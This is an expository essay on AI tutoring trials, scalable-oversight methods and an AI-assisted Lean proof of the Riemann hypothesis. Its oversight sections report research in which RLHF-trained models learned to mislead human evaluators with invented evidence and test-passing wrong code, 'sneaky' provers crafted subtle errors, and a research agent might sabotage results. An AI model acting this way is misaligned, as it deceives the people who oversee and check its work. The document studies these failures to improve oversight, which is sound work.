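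One of the synonyms Gemma gave for its single-sentence concept was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues requested "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it means brevity to both models but not to people.

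This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from such descriptions. "Lack" passes the researchers' test, at least in part, but would teach a person nothing about the concept. The experiments also mostly used concepts that people already have. The closest they came to a machine's own concept was the kind of answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma could learn a word for this kind of answer, whereas putting examples in the request generally failed. But nobody tested whether a person could learn what the word meant.

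### An imagined chess lesson

Kim and colleagues combine these ideas in an imagined lesson. A version of AlphaZero that can talk teaches a student a concept no human has named, which the researchers call super_chess_37. The student understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, where the benefits of a move are slow to appear. The program questions her, sets puzzles at the edge of her ability and explains the concept a little at a time, and she can ask it questions.

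They leave the details open, but one of the AlphaZero puzzles suggests how the lesson might go. The program starts with an ordinary sacrifice that wins the material back two moves later, and the player finds it. Then it shows her the bishop move that goes two squares too far and asks what Black will do. She answers that Black will chase the bishop away with a pawn, so White has wasted time. The program plays on to the queen sacrifice, which works. It then puts the pawn back and lets her try the same sacrifice, which now loses. She realises that White moved the bishop there to make Black move the pawn.

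The program introduces the new word only now. It shows her the other puzzle for the same concept, where White offers a pawn near its own king, and asks what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues found this question hard to answer exactly, and the grandmasters they tested saw only AlphaZero's moves. If a conversation could produce a clear answer, it would add something that the moves did not.

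To test whether the player had learned super_chess_37, Kim and colleagues would show her new positions, ask whether the concept applied, and compare her answers with the program's. If the program could not supply answers, they would check whether she won more games.

The program might use the concept perfectly and still be unable to explain it. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to state the rules of grammar. A language model attached to AlphaZero could give a fluent account of the bishop's detour that had nothing to do with why AlphaZero played it. The player might discover this when the explanation led her to wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues hope her questions would then help her and the program work out the real reason.

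### Deception, records and evaluation

A deceptive model could teach people falsehoods. Kim and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable for such a model. They wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. That position is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026 in which agents tried to avoid detection. A model can also learn to give persuasive but false answers without any plan to deceive.

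Kim and colleagues also argue that a lying model has to stay consistent through a long conversation, which gives researchers many chances to catch a contradiction, especially if they alter the network during the conversation. This may work on a model of modest ability, but a very capable model might easily stay consistent, and it could use its picture of the user to predict which mistakes she was likely to notice. How soon a false lesson is discovered also depends on the subject. A student who learns something false about chess will soon lose games because of it, but a false lesson about a slow-acting drug might go unnoticed for years.

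Another objection is that conversations leave no shared record. Researchers can publish a concept vector or a list of features for others to examine, but two people who talk to the same model will have different conversations. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a report at the end that people could correct, like the minutes of a meeting. A report would help others dispute the model's claims, but it would not show that anyone had understood them. For the chess lesson, publishing the puzzles would be more useful, because other players could try them and argue about the explanation.

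Evaluation is difficult because the learner is part of the method. Her answers determine what the model explains next, so researchers cannot repeat the same lesson with someone else. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They propose using language models as stand-in students during development, since testing with real students is slow and expensive. However, a stand-in might learn from an explanation that means nothing to people, as the case of "lack" suggests.

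Researchers can test tutors fairly even though conversations vary. They can randomly assign people to a tutor and compare their results at the end, as they do with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) did this for AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring, using material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. It found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

### Three trials of AI tutors

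Three trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI teaching works in ordinary classrooms. All three covered school and university material, which human teachers already understand, so none tested whether an AI system can teach superhuman knowledge. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
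| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Struggling students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Duration | About 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| What the tutor did | Mostly asked guiding questions | Gave hints and asked questions | Mostly gave direct answers |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | By choice, during compulsory practice | By choice |
| Amount of use | 69% reached 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
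| Effect | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 in final grades |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) reports that questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% of students' queries in the first week to 90% in the last.

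A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress in eight weeks. The figure is so high because students in poorer countries typically gain little in a year, about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations by Google's conversion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

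Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a student who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A tutor that widens the gap this way could raise average understanding without improving many people's understanding.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

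In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically on the exercise page. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. Proactive assistance in Kim and colleagues' sense also requires the model to choose what to explain and when. But the result suggests that initiating contact may not be enough to start a conversation.

The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-4o that drew on each course's materials. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer it. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant. Across all courses, the estimate was 0.29 standard deviations lower, with weaker statistical support. Recorded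 participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower with access.

If the assistant harmed only the 15% of students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that about 40% of those users had only one session, and concludes that the findings are not credible. Access could have affected other students indirectly, perhaps by encouraging them to use the private AI tools they already had. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching and grading could also have produced a large gap.

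In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) reports that the university's provost said the study had no "clear findings". The university has not yet offered the assistant to everyone. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, but much better evidence that most students will ignore a tutor if using it is optional.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how much students used the tools. Teachers in Sierra Leone set aside lesson time for Gemini and prepared the opening questions. In Tennessee, schools set aside time for practice, but students decided whether to ask for help. Students in Maryland could ignore the assistant altogether.

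Both tutors withheld answers, so that cannot explain the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Hints prevented most of the harm in Bastani and colleagues' trial, so a lack of hints may explain part of what happened in Maryland. Only two instructors there ended the semester with the assistant in the mode that guides students toward an answer. Nearly three quarters of requests in Maryland were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

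The two trials also had different comparison groups, and neither can isolate what the AI contributed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so there was more room for improvement. The classes with Gemini also got computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson format, and Google does not credit the technology alone for the results. In Tennessee, most of the schools used other practice software in the comparison classes, so a small difference is less surprising.

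Other evidence from 2026 supports giving teachers a large role. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes. The researchers helped instructors design tools for their own classes instead of giving everyone the same assistant. Students benefited, so a general failure of AI tutoring at universities probably doesn't explain the trouble in Maryland.

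*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a tutor for which teachers in Arizona chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. But nobody assigned students to use it more or less, so the more motivated students may have used it more and scored higher anyway.

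Low use may be a smaller problem for experts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", which describes a grandmaster who wants to understand super_chess_37. Low use is a bigger problem for the many voters who would need a basic grasp of what AI systems propose, because most of them will never start a conversation with an AI about it.

Experts learning a concept that only the machine has would have nobody to check the lesson for them. In Sierra Leone, the teachers knew the mathematics and could correct Gemini during the class discussion, and the examiners knew the right answers. The grandmaster would have to test the lesson by playing chess, and a scientist would have to test hers by experiment.

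## Training AI to give answers that people can check

A scientist can test an AI system's claim by experiment, but some experiments would take decades or cost too much. In those cases, she has to judge the claim by the system's argument for it. If the system knows far more than she does, a wrong argument may look right to her, and some ways of training AI make this more likely.

### When approval rewards persuasion

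Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards correct answers if raters can tell which answers are correct, but otherwise it may favor answers that sound correct, whether or not they are.

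*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read it closely. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

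| Task and source of the reward | People judged wrongly, before → after training | People accepted a wrong answer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised people's approval of their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one version of the reading task, people judged the answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

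The trained model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one comparison, the trained model's code passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more, so they had not become lazy.

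Nobody had told the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers that people would approve of, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small, and the programming reward only approximated human approval. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. An expert with an afternoon would also catch more errors than a student with ten minutes. But people who supervise fast AI systems are usually short of time, as Anthropic's engineers are when they review Claude's code.

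Wen and colleagues also tried a method that reads a model's activations. It had previously detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

### Training a strong model against a weak checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to make AI answers easier to check. They call reasoning *legible* if it is clear enough for a reader to spot any errors. They first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions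 as on those from less heavily trained versions of the model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The alternative uses a strong model, the *prover*, and a much weaker one, the *verifier*. Training goes through several rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong.
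2. The verifier trains on these solutions until it tends to score correct ones above incorrect ones.
3. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They reward a helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

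The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for that problem. In a made-up example, the prover has written four solutions, and their average score is 1:

| Final answer | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as probably wrong. Its solution has to be correct and explain why it is correct in terms a weaker model can follow.

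The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75 for her father's age. The arithmetic in that solution was correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

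Training against the small verifier also made the helpful solutions easier for people to check. People given 45 seconds judged the trained model's helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged those it wrote before training, although the model now solved many more problems. OpenAI reports that this method improved accuracy half as much as rewarding correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*, the accuracy that developers give up to get answers people can check.

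The method needs problems with known answers, which are least available where people most need help. The contractors could also have solved these problems themselves with more time, so the experiment shows that legible answers save effort, but not that people could check a system working far beyond them. Results with other verifiers give some reason to doubt that they could. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to verify anything. As AI systems improve, people could become too weak to verify their answers.

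The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model only to be correct and a second, the translator, to rewrite the first model's rough work as a clear solution with the same reasoning and answer. A "sneaky" translator, which has the right answer, is trained to write clear solutions that lead to a different one. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division, partly because training a model to make its own working look good might teach it to hide its intentions. With a translator, the first model's notes can stay unreadable, but the reader has to judge a tidy argument that may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This matters little for a maths problem, where a valid argument is enough, but more for a medical diagnosis, where the model might have based its answer on a flaw in the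 scan.

### Setting two models against each other

In prover–verifier training, the judge sees one argument at a time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposite answers. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

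Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to check only one receipt. Each debater states a total for the first half of the list and a total for the second. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about, and they split it in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single payment, and the judge checks its receipt. A debater who lies about the total must also lie about at least one payment, though she can choose which.

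The same idea works for claims whose proofs would be too long to write out. If Black has 30 possible replies to each move, a written proof that White can force a win in ten moves might have to cover about 590 trillion lines of play. In a debate, the opponent picks the replies she thinks refute the claim, and the judge watches only that one game. A judge with limited time can settle questions in the complexity class NP by checking a written proof. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, the same judge could use a debate to settle any question in PSPACE, which includes NP and many games of this kind.

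"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few pixels. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test that used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Language models that could read a story debated its contents before judges who could not. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A weaker language model acting as judge was right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

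Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas Wen and colleagues' judges became less accurate as the model learned to persuade. A likely reason is that each debater faced an opponent, and a more persuasive opponent is also better at exposing a false argument. But Khan and colleagues also gave their judges verified quotations and did not impose the three-minute limit that Wen and colleagues used.

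Earlier results on debate were mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which debates between people did not help judges who were short of time. A 2023 study found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The judges in the reading experiments lacked information that a quotation could supply. Someone judging a superhuman system may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning, so high scores in those experiments are only moderate evidence that debate would help that person. This is one reason Kirchner and colleagues chose maths, where the verifier saw everything the prover saw but was less capable.

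### True claims that are hard to defend

A debater may be right but have no short way to show it. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which most people can do easily without being able to explain how they know whose it is. Similarly, an AI system that has learned from thousands of examples might correctly predict that a new alloy will crack, and still lose the debate to an opponent with a neat but false argument.

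The opposite danger is a false argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. In the dispute over payments, the honest debater could always add up half the list. In harder disputes, she may know that her opponent's conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step is wrong.

Theorists have made some progress in reducing the work an honest debater must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original scheme assumed an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. If each extra stage of a problem doubled the work, 40 stages would take about a trillion steps. They designed debates in which the number of steps an honest debater needs to win grows much more slowly (polynomially), even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. In 2025 they proposed another design, prover–estimator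 debate, to stop debaters from winning by obfuscation. It lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as her opponent, but only under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines the demands on the judge.

These proofs assume that the judge assesses the small remaining question correctly, but a person might not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies this by varying the style of reasoning in debate speeches while keeping the facts and conclusion the same. If a judge's verdict changes with the style, she is responding to presentation, which the proofs do not rule out.

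*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The company would need to show that the agent had become good at debate, that being good at debate made it mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that its work could tolerate some errors. Wen and colleagues' models won approval without becoming more truthful, which is a reason to worry that an agent could become good at debate without becoming honest. Debate is also useful only where some errors are tolerable. A company can survive a few false results among thousands of experiments, but one false assurance about an engineered microbe could be a disaster.

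### Whether AI can do the judging

If people are poor judges, a capable AI system might replace them, since it would not get tired or need 45 seconds to check an answer. But in both methods, someone has to train the judge or confirm that its verdicts are right. That is fairly easy in maths but much harder when judging whether a research project is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, argued about their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

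Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing or from each other. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

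A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The researchers seem to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which project would succeed, so a model with better judgment would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

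Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and there is a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and asked them to design experiments and interpret the results. To reach the same performance, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

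*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers later published. The models predicted the broad directions but were much worse at predicting the specific approaches. Proposals again score well for resembling what humans chose, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

Together, these results support letting a model choose experiments when an independent measurement will show whether it chose well. They do not yet support letting it decide which research deserves attention, because people would have no good way to tell whether its judgment was better than theirs or just different.

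### Checking without understanding

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study usually picked the right answer about a story they had never read, though few could have retold the story. Likewise, the judge of the 1,024 payments learns from a single receipt which total is right, but not what the money was for.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from *explainability*, which means giving an account of how a model actually reasoned, and note that a system can have either without the other. They add that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for someone deciding today whether a bridge is safe to cross, but the engineers who maintain the bridge also need to know what would make it unsafe later.

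Checking supports what Heidari and Mohseni call critical assessment, because a judge can reject a bad answer for a reason. An oracle that gave answers without explanation would not allow this. But checking may not improve comprehension. In a short maths problem, checking and understanding are nearly the same, since anyone who follows the steps from Aliya's age to Shawna's father's also sees why he is 45. In a 300-step argument, a reader can confirm every step and still miss the idea that connects them.

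Debate may be worse than a written solution for helping people understand an answer. It saves the judge time by directing her to the one point in dispute, so she sees little of the argument that both sides accept. That undisputed part may be the most useful for understanding.

Neither method rewards a system for what its reader can do afterwards. Developers could instead give the reader a new problem to solve alone and reward the prover if she succeeds, which would bring the training closer to teaching. A small model would probably have to stand in for the reader, as Kim and colleagues suggest for developing AI teachers. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. It is an open question whether solutions that teach a small model would also teach people.

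## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that are correct but not yet understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. By the next day computers had confirmed every step, but nobody, including Alpöge, could fully explain why the hypothesis is true.

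### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, get rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. Mathematicians cannot predict the next prime from the ones before it, but they can estimate how many primes there are up to any point. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by 38,263, or about one in a million. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis as meaning that the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern. Specifically, for any large number x, the estimate is off by at most about √x × ln(x) ÷ 25, where ln is the natural logarithm. At a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

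Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains why. The factor for 2 contains the terms for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 contains those for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the factors for all the primes produces the term for every whole number exactly once, because each number can be broken down into primes in only one way. The zeta function therefore contains information about how the primes are spread out.

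Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which mathematicians draw as points on a plane. The function equals zero at infinitely many of these points, and some of the zeros follow a simple pattern. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single line, where the first coordinate is ½ (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge's proof also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions can show, for instance, how evenly the primes divide between those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

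### What the computers checked

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about a proof in Lean. The answers are in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

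1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement? A dishonest file could define "Riemann hypothesis" as 1 = 1 and prove that instead. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement.
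4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The core of such a checker is a *kernel*, a fairly simple program that tests each step against a fixed set of rules. People can trust the kernel to check a proof they could never read because they can read the kernel itself. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading 17 million lines would take one person more than 13 years of full-time work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded an independent kernel checking the proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the results depend on nearly 1.5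 million definitions and intermediate theorems but assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

These checks are stronger than any a journal's referees could have done, and they leave no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true. But a kernel accepts a proof built on a million unrelated calculations just as it accepts one built on a single brilliant idea.

### What people could explain

Buzzard said afterwards, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge had guided Claude toward the main idea, but admitted he had not mastered much of the mathematics around it.

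He said there was no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted three days later that this was a joke. He had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and made the document as long as possible because he found the big number funny. The real figure was about 60,000 pages.

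People could soon describe how the proof was organised. Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), breaks it into three steps. The proof first constructs certain weighted sums over the primes and shows that, across long stretches of numbers, they never rise much above the square root of the numbers involved. It then shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums above this limit. Finally, it uses the zeta function's mirror symmetry about the line to show that if there are no zeros on the right, there are none on the left.

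The last two steps use methods that number theorists know well. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the limit, which involves chains of *theta lifts*. These operations turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. A number theorist can learn this from the guide in an hour and still have no idea why the chain produces the limit.

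Several people have tried to fill in the rest. Rubinstein published a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the key estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. McBurnett lists a later 45-page outline by Rubinstein and a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced with Claude. Adriazola's account identifies the steps it takes on trust. Lists like these divide what remains unexplained into parts that different specialists can work on, and give a rough measure of how much is left.

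Many mathematicians want an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne discuss the proof.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, mathematicians also received one that was readable but wrong. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI and written in ordinary mathematical prose. A respected expert had spent months on it and thought it looked good so far. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Even someone who cares mainly about understanding has good reason to want computer checking, because an expert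 can read a proof and still be wrong about it, and time spent learning a false argument is mostly wasted.

### What the shorter proof shows

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that is about 224 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. The proof passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. At the reading speed Cutts assumes, a person could read it in about 16 working days instead of 13 years.

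Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by removing code that the final theorems never used. According to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this would have cut it by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the lines. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Sernau's team had to rewrite the proof instead of just trimming it.

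The shorter proof shows that more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, so the original's length was never good evidence that people could not understand the theorem. But this doesn't show that anyone understands it now, because Claude did some of the rewriting and the line count doesn't measure how much the people involved learned. A single line of Lean can have the computer do a calculation, so a short proof may omit steps that a human reader needs. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition, with documentation and a guide, that is about four times as long as the compact one.

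Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, scaling down from the 250,000 pages that Alpöge called a joke. Scaling down from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither figure is reliable, because the compact code packs more into each line, but specialists already read proofs of a few hundred pages.

Some people have also applied the method to new problems. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended it to further families of zeta functions, assuming that three published theorems are correct. This would normally be a good sign that people understand the method, but McBurnett notes that AI did much of the searching, drafting and formalising behind all these efforts. To find out what people have learned, someone would have to ask them to explain, without using AI, which parts of the argument would fail for a slightly different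 function and why.

### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had considered this situation a year earlier. Cutts quotes him saying that he would not count a huge Lean file as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis: "I just don't care that that exists." De Toffoli and Duede argue more fully, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof must be intelligible to people and shareable between them. For most of history, no one could prove a new theorem without grasping the key ideas, so at least one person understood each new proof. A proof also lets a mathematician check the result for herself instead of taking someone's word for it.

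De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why people can trust these proofs anyway is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. On this view, a readable proof is an approximation of an ideal formal one. They think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

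Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the formal definition of proof to David Hilbert, who about a century ago defined a proof as a list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Alpöge's file meets this kind of standard better than almost anything in a journal. Nesterov draws a comparison with software, since people readily call something a chess program even if nobody can say what insight it uses to win. Cutts likewise argues that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable tool has to accept the file as a proof.

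De Toffoli and Duede's point about checking is weaker than their point about ideas. A mathematician can download the file and check the proof herself by running a kernel she has read. She has to trust her computer, but she no longer has to trust Alpöge, and she depends less on other people than she would with a long paper outside her field. But running the check doesn't teach her any of the ideas in the proof.

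The disagreement is therefore about what "proof" means. Both sides can agree that the hypothesis is true and that people do not yet understand why. For some purposes, knowing that it is true is enough. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for instance, the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalised hypothesis. That guarantee no longer depends on an assumption, and would hold even if nobody ever read Alpöge's proof.

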